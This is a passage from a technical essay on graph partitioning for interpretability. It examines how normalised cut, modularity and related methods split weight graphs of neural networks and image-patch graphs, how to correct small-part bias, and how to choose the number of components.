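| VGG (a convolutional network for photographs), L2 | 8.70 | 1.73 |
| VGG, L1 | 4.70 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the average chance of leaving a component is only 6%, although shuffling should have destroyed any organisation. This is probably because L1 and L2 penalties leave a few large weights among many tiny ones. Training concentrates the large weights on certain neurons. Shuffling scatters them, so many neurons end up with one or two heavy edges and form something close to dangling sets. If so, comparing these trained networks with shuffled copies makes them look much less clusterable than they are. Filan and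 colleagues say that L1 and L2 regularisation have irregular effects and sometimes produce "spuriously clusterable networks".

It would have been better to keep every network, remove the detached groups from the trained and shuffled graphs by the same rule, and report the number of nodes removed and the n-cut before and after.

### Splitting a large group to balance the volumes

Normalised cut can also make the parts too equal. *Spectral Clustering with Imbalanced Data* (Qian and Saligrama, 2013) gives the condition for this. Let y be the smaller natural group's share of the total volume, and let q be the cut value of the natural division divided by the cut value of a division into two equal halves. The equal halves have the lower normalised cut when q > 4y(1 − y).

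For a natural group with 30% of the volume, the limit is 0.84, so the natural boundary is preferred to the equal cut if its edges weigh less than 84% as much. The limit falls to 0.51 for a group with 15% of the volume and to 0.19 for one with 5%, so smaller groups need cleaner boundaries.

In a simple example, 20 nodes form a chain in which every edge has weight 1 except the one between the third and fourth nodes, which has weight 0.5. The weak edge is the natural place to cut, and cutting it gives an n-cut of 0.5/4.5 + 0.5/32.5 = 0.126. Cutting between the tenth and eleventh nodes gives 1/18 + 1/19 = 0.108, so normalised cut breaks an edge that is twice as strong to balance the volumes. If the weak edge had weight 0.4, the natural cut would have the lower n-cut, at 0.103 compared with 0.109.

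Weight graphs resemble such chains because their edges run only between adjacent layers. If all 399,872 edges of the digit network had the same weight, separating the input pixels and the first hidden layer from the later layers would divide the volume 58% to 42% and give an n-cut of 0.337. When Filan and colleagues divided their pruned digit networks into two components, the average n-cut was 0.333, compared with 0.330 for the shuffled copies. Both values are close to 0.337, which suggests that the two components were little more than early layers and late layers. That would also explain why none of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. Shuffling the weights within a layer leaves their total unchanged, so it does not affect the value of a cut along a layer boundary.

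The choice of edge weights can determine whether a ratio cut splits a large cluster or cuts off a few points at the edge of the data. Qian and Saligrama generated 1,000 points from two overlapping clouds, one with 85% of the points and the other with 15%. They connected each point to its 30 nearest neighbours and gave closer neighbours larger edge weights. When the weights fell slowly with distance, the ratio cut was lowest for a line through the middle of the large cloud. When the weights fell four times as fast, that minimum disappeared, but cutting off a few points at the very edge of the data could then score well.

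### Adding a constant to every edge

The simplest correction for small parts is to add a weak edge between every pair of nodes. If the graph has N nodes, the analyst adds τ/N to every entry of the affinity matrix, including the diagonal, which raises each node's degree by τ. Zhang and Rohe explain that this works because nearly all of a tiny set's new edge weight leads out of it, compared with only half for a set containing half of the nodes. In general, a set S gains τ|S| in volume, and the weight leaving it increases by τ|S| × (N − |S|)/N.

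The ten-node graph shows how much depends on τ:

| τ | Isolating the pair | Separating a–d from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | 0.116 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.456 | 0.344 |
| 2.77 (the average degree) | 0.684 | 0.548 |

With τ = 0.1, separating the pair still gives the lower n-cut. Above about τ = 0.23, the other division has the lower n-cut. If τ is very large, the artificial edges far outweigh the real ones and the n-cut of every division approaches 1.

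Zhang and Rohe derive limits for a suitable τ. If τ equals the average degree of a tiny set, that set's fraction rises to at least nearly one half. For a large set, the fraction rises by less than τ divided by the set's average degree. So τ should be at least comparable to the degrees in the sparse fringe but well below those in the core. These degrees are unknown until the fringe is identified, so Zhang and Rohe use the average degree of the whole graph, a rule of thumb from earlier work. On their 37 networks, this choice typically raised the size of the smaller part from hundreds of nodes to thousands.

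The extra computation is small. The Lanczos method can multiply each vector by the original sparse matrix and then add τ/N times the sum of the vector's entries to every entry of the result, which avoids storing an edge for every pair of nodes. A related version adds τ only to the degrees. It gave the same divisions in Zhang and Rohe's tests, and by their estimate ran about eight times faster than spectral clustering without a correction, because it had fewer nearly equal eigenvalues to separate.

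The correction makes the placement of the outliers almost arbitrary. With τ = 1, putting i and j in the same component as a–d, to which they have no edge, gives an n-cut of 0.349, 1.5% above the best value, so the membership of such nodes should not be interpreted. The correction also changes the n-cut values. The middle split scores 0.344 with the correction and 0.116 on the original graph, and published n-cuts should come from the original graph.

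The more serious weakness is the assumption that small sets have lower degrees than the core. If the edge between i and j had a weight of 5, both would have higher degrees than any other node. Isolating them would give an n-cut of 0.19 with τ = 1, compared with 0.30 for the middle split, and would still give the lower n-cut with τ at the average degree. In a weight graph, two neurons joined by one exceptionally large weight could cause this.

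### Reweighting nodes and adapting edges to local density

Marin and colleagues argue that uneven density causes both the sparse bias and the dense bias, and that evening out the density corrects them. One way to do this is to weight each node by the inverse of its local density, as though adding extra copies of the nodes in sparse regions. Another is to make similarity fall off more slowly with distance in sparse regions.

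Only the second approach reconnects an isolated pair. If each of the ten nodes gets a weight of 1 divided by its degree, weighted average association (higher is better) is 1.97 for isolating the pair and 1.91 for the middle split. The weights change how much each node counts, but they don't strengthen the weak edge between the pair and the rest.

Adaptive similarity changes the edge weights. The similarity of two points at distance d is commonly exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ, the bandwidth, sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. The adaptive version replaces σ² with the product of two local bandwidths, each equal to the distance from a point to its Kth nearest neighbour. Suppose two outliers lie 1 unit apart and each is 5 units from the nearest ordinary point. With σ = 1 everywhere, each outlier has a similarity of 0.61 to the other and 0.000004 to the ordinary point. If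 the outliers have a local bandwidth of 5 and the ordinary point has one of 1, these similarities rise to 0.98 and 0.08, so the pair is no longer isolated.

A still simpler version connects each node only to its K nearest neighbours, with edges of weight 1. If K is 3, each member of an isolated pair must connect to at least two nodes outside it, so at least two-thirds of the pair's volume leads out. This holds if two nodes are connected whenever either is among the other's K nearest, but the pair may stay isolated if both must be. An isolated group of more than K nodes can also stay isolated, since its members' K nearest neighbours may all be in the group.

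On a standard collection of photographs in which a user draws a box around an object, the average error of normalised cut fell from 17.6% with a fixed bandwidth to 12.4% with nearest neighbours, and that of average association fell from 20.4% to 12.2%. The two objectives give similar results with nearest neighbours because all the nodes have nearly the same degree, so dividing by volume is almost the same as dividing by the number of nodes. The correction needs no labels and only one parameter, K, but it needs a distance between nodes, which image patches have and neurons in a weight graph, with only their edges, do not. An analyst could keep each neuron's K heaviest edges, but that would not create connections that the network lacks.

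### Setting a minimum size

Qian and Saligrama instead keep the minimum-cut objective but require every part to contain at least a share δ of the nodes. In the ten-node graph, the pair is too small when δ = 0.3, so the method chooses the middle split. When δ = 0.2, the pair is just large enough, and the method separates it because that division has the lowest cut value, 0.05. Unlike METIS, this method lets the parts have very different sizes as long as none is below the limit.

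The constrained problem is NP-hard, so the method builds many versions of the graph, runs ordinary spectral clustering on each, discards any result with a part that is too small, and chooses the remaining division with the lowest cut value on one fixed reference graph. The versions differ mainly in how many neighbours each node gets. A node whose density rank is R, from 0 for the sparsest to 1 for the densest, gets k(λ + 2(1 − λ)R) neighbours. With k = 30 and λ = 0.5, a node with a rank of 0.1 gets 18 neighbours and one with a rank of 0.9 gets 42. Thinning the edges in sparse regions reduces the cut value along a natural gap, which lowers q without changing y.

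Marin and colleagues recommend strengthening connections in sparse regions rather than thinning them. Strengthening protects against isolating outliers, while thinning helps to find a true boundary between groups of unequal size. Thinning also makes outliers easier to isolate, which is why it needs the size limit. An analyst should therefore identify which error has occurred before choosing a correction.

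The main drawback, apart from having to repeat the clustering for every setting, is that the user must know δ in advance. Among the 86,016 neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied, even a minimum size of 1% would exclude every group of fewer than 861 neurons, including their group of six that favours words beginning with a vowel. All corrections for small parts carry this risk to some degree, because they cannot distinguish a small group with a real function from one that arises by accident from the edge weights.

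### Removing weakly connected nodes first

Many analysts clean the graph before cutting it. Zhang and Rohe, for example, discard every node that is not connected to the main body of the graph. A stricter rule removes all nodes with a degree below some limit. Analysts have to apply this rule repeatedly, because removing a node lowers the degrees of its neighbors. With a limit of 1.02, the first pass removes only j from the ten-node graph. This leaves node i with a degree of 0.05, so the second pass removes it. The remaining eight nodes divide in the middle with an n-cut of 0.125.

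Removing weakly connected nodes takes almost no computation and makes the exclusions explicit, but it leaves those nodes without a component. The analyst can later assign each one to the component where it has the most edge weight, but there is little reason to trust that assignment. Removal also misses strongly joined pairs, for the same reason that adding a constant does. Searching for groups with little total outgoing weight would catch these pairs, but that search is itself a graph-cut problem.

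### Anchoring the cut with labelled examples

An analyst who knows something about the desired groups can add that knowledge to the graph. For image segmentation, *PANC* takes patches from other photographs that the user has labelled "foreground" or "background" and adds them to the graph as extra nodes. It also adds an anchor node for each label and connects every labelled patch to the matching anchor. The weight of each connection is κ times the labelled patch's average similarity to the patches of the new photograph. PANC then solves the ordinary normalised cut problem and keeps only the result for the new photograph. The labels do not fix the side of any patch in that photograph, but patches that resemble the labelled foreground tend to be grouped with it.

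The method aims mainly to stop TokenCut from choosing the wrong object and to help with images in which all the patches look alike, but its edge formula also gives some protection against tiny parts. Two patches with cosine similarity S are joined by an edge of weight exp(S/0.7), which ranges from 0.24 for opposite patches to 4.17 for identical ones. This minimum works much like adding a constant to every edge, so no small group can be nearly disconnected in a photograph with thousands of patches.

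The published scores are the average percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions. With the same underlying vision model, PANC scored 66.5 and TokenCut 62.1 on DUTS, a collection of everyday scenes. On CrackForest, which shows thin cracks in road surfaces, PANC scored 91.0 and TokenCut 46.2. Another method that uses no labels had already scored 82.3 on CrackForest, so labels do not explain the whole gain over TokenCut. The anchors also seem to matter, since with labelled patches but no anchors the scores fell to 58.0 on DUTS and 72.5 on CrackForest.

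According to the paper, those two figures come from tests on small subsets of the images with a smaller vision model, yet the complete method scores exactly the same there as in the main test (66.5 and 91.0). Such a coincidence is unlikely, so the tests may not have used the settings the paper describes.

The best κ depends heavily on the images. On CrackForest it was 1,000, but on DUTS raising κ from 1 to 1,000 lowered the score from 66.5 to 59.5. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered the scores only to 63.8 and 88.3 on average, but reversing half lowered them to 29.2 and 53.7. The user must also provide five to thirty annotated images. The time for the eigenvector step grows with the cube of the number of patches, including the labelled ones.

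In principle, an analyst could anchor a graph of neurons in the same way, using neurons whose function is already known. The components would then partly reflect the choice of anchors, so finding the known neurons together would no longer be evidence for the division.

### Signs of a spurious division

The number of nodes in each component is the easiest check, and researchers should always publish it with the n-cut. It also helps to report each component's volume and the fraction it contributes to the n-cut. In the ten-node graph, the pair holds only 7% of the volume, which the excellent total of 0.026 does not show. Similar sizes do not guarantee a good division, because a cut through a large natural group also produces them. Counting each component's neurons in each layer shows whether a component boundary simply follows a layer boundary.

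A near-zero n-cut is suspicious, especially in a network not trained to be modular, because it may result from a detached group. With many components, such a group can be hard to detect from the total, since one among twelve lowers it only slightly. Checking the twelve fractions separately would show one value near zero and the others at about 0.7 or 0.8.

The eigenvectors can reveal a small component before any grouping takes place. In the ten-node graph, the second eigenvector has entries of about 1 for i and j and between −0.04 and −0.11 for all the other nodes. Its two largest entries account for 97% of the sum of squares, compared with 29% in the nine-node graph, where the second eigenvector describes the middle split. Adding the pair moves the middle split to the third eigenvector, in which i and j have the same sign as a–d, so splitting at zero would wrongly group them with a–d.

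Zhang and Rohe found eigenvectors with the same concentration on a few nodes in a Facebook communication network, a doctor referral network and maps of brain connections, and adding a constant spread out their entries. Discarding the concentrated eigenvectors is an alternative, but it requires computing many more eigenvectors and choosing a cutoff for concentration. It may also remove a real group, because six neurons with strong internal connections would produce the same pattern as an accidental group. The analyst should therefore examine the nodes with the largest entries before discarding an eigenvector.

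## Choosing the number of components

The corrections described so far improve a division into a given number of components, k, but analysts rarely know what k should be. They can fix k in advance, keep splitting the graph until the value of the next cut is too high, or use community detection, which determines k during the search. Each option replaces the choice of k with another choice, and all can go wrong on layered graphs.

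### Why the lowest n-cut does not give the number

*Identification of Natural Modularity*, a LessWrong post from a 2022 training programme in AI alignment, uses a deck of 52 cards to illustrate the difficulty. Each card is a node connected to the 12 other cards of its suit and the three other cards of its face value.

| Division | k | n-cut | n-cut ÷ k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole deck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
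| Two pairs of suits | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Suits | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Face values | 13 | 10.4 | 0.8 |

The undivided deck has the lowest n-cut. The post gives 0.2 for the suits, but that is the fraction for a single suit. A commenter suggests dividing the n-cut by k to get the chance of leaving a component, but the undivided deck still has the lowest value. In the pruned digit networks of Filan and colleagues, this chance rises from 17% at k = 2 to 74% at k = 12.

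The post proposes calling k a "natural module number" if exactly one division into k parts has the lowest n-cut, so that k alone identifies the division. For the deck, 4 is natural but 2 is not, because there are three equally good ways to pair the suits. The post lists 1, 4, 13 and 52, but 13 does not meet its definition. Dividing the deck by face value gives an n-cut of 10.4, but so does keeping three suits whole and breaking the fourth into ten pieces, or any other way of breaking the suits into 13 pieces. The definition therefore excludes the grouping by face value, one of the two it was meant to find.

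Another problem is that exact ties are rare in weighted graphs, so nearly every k would count as natural. The post acknowledges this and leaves open how to treat divisions that are almost the same or have almost equal n-cuts. Graphs of neural networks nearly always have weights, so the measure isn't yet usable for them.

### Looking for a gap in the eigenvalues

The eigengap rule sets the number of components, k, from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. A graph with k well-separated components has k eigenvalues close to zero, and the next one is much larger. The four smallest eigenvalues of the nine-node graph from the earlier sections are 0, 0.11, 0.82 and 1.18. The biggest jump comes after the second, so the rule gives two components.

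In the ten-node graph, where a nearly detached pair replaces the single outlier, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.03, 0.12 and 1.18, so the rule gives three components, the two groups of four and the pair. In a sparse graph with thousands of dangling sets, the rule could give a k in the thousands, or there could be no clear gap.

The eigengap rule may fail in a different way on the digit networks. The sum of the k lowest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut, so the increase in n-cut from each extra component is a rough estimate of the next eigenvalue. In the pruned digit networks without dropout, the second component adds 0.33 to the n-cut, and each later component, up to k = 12, adds between 0.83 and 0.87. The only jump comes after k = 2, so the rule would probably choose two components. That is the only value of k at which the main result of Filan and colleagues disappears.

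### Sweeping over k

Filan and colleagues used k = 12 for their main results and checked whether the results depended on this choice. They trained 40 pruned networks on either handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing, with or without dropout, making ten networks for each of the four conditions. They divided each network into 2, 4, 7 and 10 components and compared it with 320 shuffled copies of itself. The n-cuts below are averages for the digit networks, and the last column covers all four conditions.

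| k | No dropout: trained | No dropout: shuffled | Dropout: trained | Dropout: shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0 of 40 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 2.042 | 1.840 | 2.039 | 37 of 40 |
| 7 | 4.556 | 4.710 | 4.222 | 4.712 | 40 of 40 |
| 10 | 7.137 | 7.397 | 6.688 | 7.421 | 39 of 40 |

They conjecture that their findings hold for any k that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

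The sweep is good evidence that the choice of k = 12 did not produce the result, but it doesn't identify a best k. For the digit networks with dropout, the trained networks' chance of leaving a component is below that of the shuffled copies by 5.0 percentage points at k = 4, 7.0 at k = 7, 7.3 at k = 10, and 7.5 at k = 12, the value used in the main experiment. The difference levels off without reaching a peak, so it gives an analyst who wants to interpret particular components no reason to prefer k = 7 over k = 12. Comparing the components across values of k would be more useful, since a group of neurons that stays together at several values depends less on the choice.

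### Why two components follow the layers

As the previous section suggested, k = 2 may behave differently because the two components are probably early and late layers, and shuffling within layers does not change the value of that split. The calculation there gave every edge the same weight. A more realistic version uses the typical size of the weights in each layer. Neither calculation is from Filan and colleagues.

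The digit network has 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. If its weights come from Glorot initialisation, a common way to set weights before training, each weight is drawn uniformly from −x to x, where x is √(6/(a + b)) for a layer of weights with a inputs and b outputs. The average absolute weight in that layer is then x/2.

| Weights between | Number | Average size | Total |
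|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels and first hidden layer | 200,704 | 0.038 | 7,623 |
| Each adjacent pair of hidden layers | 65,536 | 0.054 | 3,547 |
| Last hidden layer and outputs | 2,560 | 0.075 | 192 |

Cutting after the first hidden layer removes a weight of 3,547. The early side has a volume of 2 × 7,623 + 3,547 = 18,793, and the late side has a volume of 2 × (3,547 + 3,547 + 192) + 3,547 = 18,119. The n-cut is 3,547/18,793 + 3,547/18,119, or about 0.38. Cutting after the second hidden layer gives an n-cut of 0.46. Cutting at any other layer boundary gives more than 1, as does a typical random division into halves.

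Two side-by-side components that each span all the layers would beat 0.38 only if each kept more than about 80% of its edge weight inside. Nothing in the results suggests that these networks divide so cleanly, so the best two-way split is probably still between early and late layers.

The equal-weight version gave an n-cut of 0.34, close to the published values of 0.31 to 0.33 for the trained networks, where training and pruning have changed the layer totals. Some shuffled copies average up to 0.009 below the trained networks, which could not happen if every division followed a layer boundary exactly. The divisions probably put a few neurons on the other side of the boundary.

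The explanation also fits the results for larger k. A component made of whole layers needs at least two adjacent layers to have any edges inside it, so six layers can form at most three such components. With the Glorot weights, the best way to divide the network into four along layer boundaries has an n-cut of about 2.5, well above the 2.0 that the trained networks reach. At k = 4 the components must therefore split some of the layers, and the arrangement of the weights within a layer begins to affect the n-cut.

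### Splitting until the next cut is too costly

A stopping rule lets k vary from one graph to the next. DiffCut, Couairon and colleagues' method for segmenting photographs, uses one. Like Shi and Malik's recursive method, it searches for the splitting point with the lowest n-cut, then treats each part as a separate graph, with degrees recomputed from the edges inside it. It stops splitting a part when the n-cut of the next split exceeds a threshold τ (0.5 by default).

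In the nine-node graph, the first split has an n-cut of 0.12. Splitting the group a–d next would give an n-cut of 1.33, and splitting e–i would give at least 1.04, so any threshold between 0.12 and 1.04 produces two components. When all the nodes are equally connected, every split has an n-cut of about 1, so a useful threshold has to be lower than that.

Couairon and colleagues built AutoSC, a version of the eigengap rule, for comparison. It tries four exponents for the affinities, picks the one that produces the largest gap relative to the eigenvalues, and takes k from the position of that gap. The scores are the average percentage overlap with the true regions.

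| Image collection | AutoSC | DiffCut |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Pascal Context | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| COCO-Object | 29.8 | 32.0 |
| COCO-Stuff-27 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Cityscapes | 25.3 | 28.4 |
| ADE20K | 38.9 | 42.4 |

The two methods perform nearly equally on the first two datasets, but DiffCut does clearly better on Cityscapes and ADE20K, whose labels distinguish many kinds of object.

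The best threshold depends on how the analyst weights the edges. DiffCut beats AutoSC on Cityscapes for any threshold from 0.35 to 0.67 with its usual exponent of ten, but only from 0.92 to 0.96 with an exponent of one. A larger exponent shrinks the weak affinities between regions, which lowers the n-cut of each split. A threshold of 0.5 therefore has no special meaning for graphs with other edge weights. In the untrained digit network, it would allow the split between early and late layers, which has an n-cut of 0.38, and splitting would probably stop there.

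The best threshold also depends on what the analyst wants to find. COCO-Object and COCO-Stuff-27 contain the same photographs with different labels. Couairon and colleagues used 200 labelled images to choose among thresholds of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. For COCO-Object, which requires finer objects, 0.75 was best and raised the score from 32.0 to 38.7. For COCO-Stuff-27, 0.35 was best and raised the score from 46.1 to 48.6. A photograph therefore has no single correct number of components, and there is no obvious reason why a network should have one. An analyst can use labels to choose the level of detail for photographs, but neurons have no such labels, so the threshold would have to be tuned on something else, such as the effects of ablation.

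Even using the correct number of components does not always improve the division. In a separate test, Couairon and colleagues ran k-means on the same model's features, using either the true number of regions in each photograph or one fixed number for all photographs. Using the true number raised the score on VOC from 70.8 to 79.5 but lowered it on COCO-Stuff-27 from 37.8 to 36.4.

### Letting modularity decide

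Community detection usually maximises modularity, Q, which compares the edge weight inside the components with the amount expected by chance. Each component contributes the share of the graph's total edge weight that lies inside it, minus the square of its share of the total volume, and Q is the sum of these contributions. The squared term is the share of edge weight expected inside the component if the edges were rearranged at random while each node kept its degree.

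In the nine-node graph, splitting the two main groups keeps 94% of the edge weight within components. The components hold 48% and 52% of the volume, so the share expected by chance is 0.48² + 0.52², or about 50%, and Q is 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44. Q is 0 if the graph is left whole, slightly below 0 if only node i is separated, and 0.42 if the two main groups are split and i becomes a third component. Q is therefore highest for two components, a number that was not specified in advance.

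The n-cut has no such correction for chance. When all the components have the same volume, the two measures are related by a simple formula:

Q = 1 − n-cut/k − 1/k

The last term makes Q comparable across different values of k. For the deck of cards, Q is 0 for the whole deck, 0.37 for pairs of suits, 0.55 for single suits and 0.12 for face values, so maximizing Q picks the single suits.

This random baseline is a poor fit for a weight graph because it assumes that any two nodes can share an edge, including two neurons in the same layer. In the untrained digit network, whose weights are all random, cutting after the first hidden layer still gives a Q of 0.31. Maximizing modularity would therefore also tend to divide the network by layer. Shuffling weights only within their layers is a stricter baseline.

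Modularity also has a resolution limit, which Fortunato and Barthélemy described in 2007. By the definition of Q, merging components A and B raises Q whenever the edge weight between them exceeds vol(A) × vol(B)/2W, where W is the total edge weight of the graph. Without node i, the two groups of four each have a volume of 12.8 and W is also 12.8, so the threshold is 6.4. The weight between the groups is 0.8, so they stay separate. If the same eight nodes belonged to a graph with more than eight times the total weight, the threshold would fall below 0.8 and merging the groups would raise Q, even though the groups themselves were unchanged.

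Maximising modularity can wrongly merge small groups, which is the reverse of minimum cut's error of splitting off small parts. Suppose a graph has a million edges of weight 1, and six of its neurons all connect to one another but have only one edge in total to another group. The six have a volume of 31, so merging them with the other group raises modularity unless that group's volume exceeds about 64,500. The n-cut has no equivalent effect, because a component's fraction depends only on its own edges.

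### Five groups of heads in GPT-2

Wang used modularity to group the attention heads of GPT-2. The edges rest on a coupling coefficient, which measures how far the directions in which one head writes its output overlap with those that a later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the earlier head's output matrix, R is a matrix through which the later head reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C ranges from 0 to 1. Each pair of heads has three values of C, because the later head can use what it reads in its queries, keys or values.

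About 47% of these values are well above chance, so keeping them all would give a very dense graph. Wang compares each value with others of the same type at the same distance between layers and keeps only the exceptional ones, 1,051 out of 28,512. The weight of the edge between two heads is the number of values kept for that pair, from one to three. The main body of the graph contains 133 of the 144 heads. The Louvain algorithm divides it into groups of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Every group spans at least eight of the twelve layers, so the groups do not simply follow the layers.

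Louvain starts from a random order of nodes, so Wang ran it with ten random seeds. Nine runs gave five groups and one gave six, with Q between 0.264 and 0.285. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement, averaged 0.84 between the first run and the others, with a low of 0.67. Some heads moved between groups, but the five known copying heads stayed together every time. The earlier ablation result is for the 30-head group that contains these five. Disabling only the other 25 heads in that group still removed 72.9% of the model's copying ability.

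Agreement across seeds shows that the search is fairly stable at one resolution, but other resolutions could give a different number of groups. The resolution is a setting in the formula for Q, normally 1, that multiplies the expected weight. Raising it produces smaller groups, which may matter in larger models. In GPT-2-large, the group with most of the copying heads contains 184 of the 720 heads, and in Pythia-2.8B, another open language model, it contains 443 of 1,024. Disabling the Pythia group destroyed 97.1% of copying, while disabling the same number of heads outside it destroyed 2.9%. The group is clearly important for copying, but 443 heads are too many to interpret as one part. The resolution limit could be partly responsible for the group's size, and raising the setting would show whether the group splits.

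### Neuron groups at several resolutions

Shilov and colleagues avoid modularity's resolution limit by using Leiden with a different objective, the Constant Potts Model. Two groups merge only if the average edge weight over all pairs of nodes between them exceeds a constant, γ. The rest of the graph doesn't affect whether they merge. In the nine-node graph, i's average connection to its neighbours is 0.125, so a γ of 0.1 keeps it with them and a γ of 0.2 separates it. The analyst still has to choose γ in place of k.

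Shilov and colleagues built a graph of Llama neurons in which each edge weight is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which two neurons' joint appearances exceed what their separate frequencies predict. They ran Leiden at 14 values of γ from 0.25 to 2,048 and counted the new passages on which at least one group passed their tests. The best single value, 256, covered 5.7% of passages, and the best pair covered 8.1%. The six values from 32 to 1,024 covered 10.28%, and all 14 covered only 10.37%. The researchers selected the same six values using only the passages from which they had built the graph.

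The tests use KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A group passes for a set of layers if three conditions hold:

- disabling the group changes the prediction by at least 0.7;
- disabling all the neurons of the same type in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7;
- disabling all of them except the group changes it by at most 0.2.

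The last two interventions leave unchanged the few neurons that rank among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of passages. For the group of six that favours a vowel after "an", the median changes over 8,000 passages were 4.99, 3.15 and 0.053, so the group passes easily. Groups made by randomly swapping neurons within layers passed on about 3% of passages.

Coverage falls as the requirements become stricter. A single group accounts for at least four layers on 8.7% of passages and for at least twelve layers on 3.3%. When groups are limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, the share of passages on which a group accounts for at least one layer falls to 6.7%. These results support many individual groups but not a division of the model into parts, because roughly nine in ten passages have no group that passes.

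At each resolution a neuron belongs to one group, but groups pooled across resolutions can overlap, so the combined result has no single number of components. Shilov and colleagues regard the overlap as an advantage, because a neuron may serve several functions. The size of a group is also partly arbitrary. On 100 passages where the vowel group passed, keeping two of its six neurons changed the prediction by 0.07, compared with 0.06 for all six, so an analyst could reasonably report a group of two and treat the other four neurons as redundant.

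### Inferring the number from a statistical model

Peixoto includes a normalised cut function in graph-tool, a network-analysis library, only for comparison. In *Source code for graph_tool.inference.norm_cut*, he tells users not to apply it "without understanding the consequences" and recommends that they always prefer methods based on statistical inference.

One consequence is clear from the code, although the warning lists none. The function lets the number of groups vary and by default starts from a single group, which has an n-cut of zero, the lowest possible score. An unrestricted search therefore cannot improve the score by dividing the graph. If the analyst fixes k instead, the method returns k components even when the graph is random.

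Peixoto prefers methods that fit a block model, in which the probability of an edge between two nodes depends on which groups they belong to. These methods add a group only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity, so they can return a single group for the whole graph. This is an advantage for graphs of neurons, whose components nobody can check by eye. It matters less for photographs, where DiffCut's results can be compared with labelled regions. A general block model would still tend to find the layers of a weight graph, because the layers determine which edges can exist. The analyst would have to build the layers into the model to find anything else.

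## When feature similarity does not reflect content

The components of a similarity graph can only be as meaningful as its edge weights. Most of the image graphs described earlier take those weights from the cosine similarity of learned features, which relies on three assumptions:

- Items that belong together are more similar to one another than to other items.
- Items from different groups have a similarity close to zero, so little weight crosses the boundary between them.
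- No direction unrelated to content accounts for much of the difference between items.

Explaining the last assumption takes some geometry. A patch's feature is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a straight line through that space, and every patch has a coordinate along it. The more the coordinates vary along a direction, the more that direction affects which patches count as similar.

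Learned features can violate all three assumptions. The method can still divide the graph, but the boundary may have little to do with content, and a better solver or a different number of components won't help.

### How a shared offset makes everything similar

Two patches with the features (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0, because the products of their matching entries add up to 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If the model adds 5 to the third number of every patch, the features become (1, 1, 5) and (1, −1, 5). Their similarity rises to 25/27, or about 0.93, although the offset carries no information about either patch.

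Centring removes the offset by subtracting the average feature of all the patches. If that average is (0, 0, 5), subtracting it recovers the original vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), whose similarity is 0. The average has to come from many patches, because centring any two different vectors on their own average gives a similarity of −1. For these two, that average would be (1, 0, 5), which leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0).

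With an offset this large, a good cut scores almost the same as a bad one. In a graph of two equal groups with similarities of 1 inside them and 0.01 between them, separating the groups gives an n-cut of 0.02. If the similarity between the groups rises to 0.93, the n-cut is 0.96, barely below the 1.00 for a split that takes half of each group. TokenCut's threshold of 0.2 would then set every edge weight to 1.

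Real models can have very large offsets. *IsoScore* (2021) reports that the entries of GPT-2's average vector range from −32 to 198 on a collection of Wikipedia text. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that the average similarity between random pairs of word representations approached 1 in GPT-2 and the language model BERT, and concluded that the representations occupy a narrow cone. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) repeats the objection that, whatever the shape of the data, this average approaches 1 whenever the mean is far from the origin and is 0 after centring. An average of 0 after centring is therefore not evidence that content determines the remaining similarities.

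Centring can also split a region that fills most of a picture into pieces. In the idealised photograph with 100 object patches and 800 background patches, the average feature lies close to the background. Centring therefore leaves the background vectors only an eighth as long as the object vectors, so small differences between background patches change their angles far more.

Correlation graphs of neurons avoid the simplest form of the problem, because a correlation is the cosine similarity of two neurons' activations after subtracting each neuron's average. But inputs that raise all the activations together would still make every correlation high.

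### A pattern that appears on pure noise

A few directions can hold most of the variation even after centring. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a study of bias tests for word representations, reports that such high-variance directions dominate cosine similarity and can mask meaningful differences along the others.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are successors to DINO, the model that TokenCut was designed for. They do better on tasks where researchers train a small extra network on their features, but TokenCut works much worse on them. Lin, Qin and colleagues looked for the reason in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*. Pareidolia is the human tendency to see faces and other patterns where there are none, and their test uses pure noise, as studies of human pareidolia do:

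1. Give the model a picture of 448 by 448 pixels in which every colour value is random and independent of the others.
2. Collect the keys of the patches in the last layer and subtract their average.
3. Find the perpendicular directions along which the keys vary most, in decreasing order.
4. For each direction, place the patches' coordinates on the patch grid and measure whether neighbouring patches have similar values.
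5. Keep the directions from the top of the list until one shows no spatial pattern.

Step 4 measures Moran's I, which is close to 1 if neighbours have nearly equal values and close to 0 if the values are scattered at random. With 784 patches, a direction passes if its Moran's I is at least about 0.11. The pixels are independent and the patches don't overlap, so any pattern must come from the model. In DINOv3-B, a mid-sized version, the first six directions form smooth waves across the picture, with a Moran's I of 0.96 or more. In DINO-B, they are faint gradients.

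Lin and colleagues call this pattern the model's template. In DINOv2-B, it occupies 62 of 768 directions (8%), which account for 53% of the variance on real photographs. In DINOv3-B, it occupies 13 of 768 (2%), which account for 65%. These directions make up the same shares of the squared distances between patches, so most of the difference between two typical patches is unrelated to what they show.

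A small calculation shows how this misleads a cut. Suppose that 65% of each centred feature's squared length comes from the template and 35% from content. One pair of patches has the same content but opposite positions in the template, while the other pair has unrelated content but the same position in the template:

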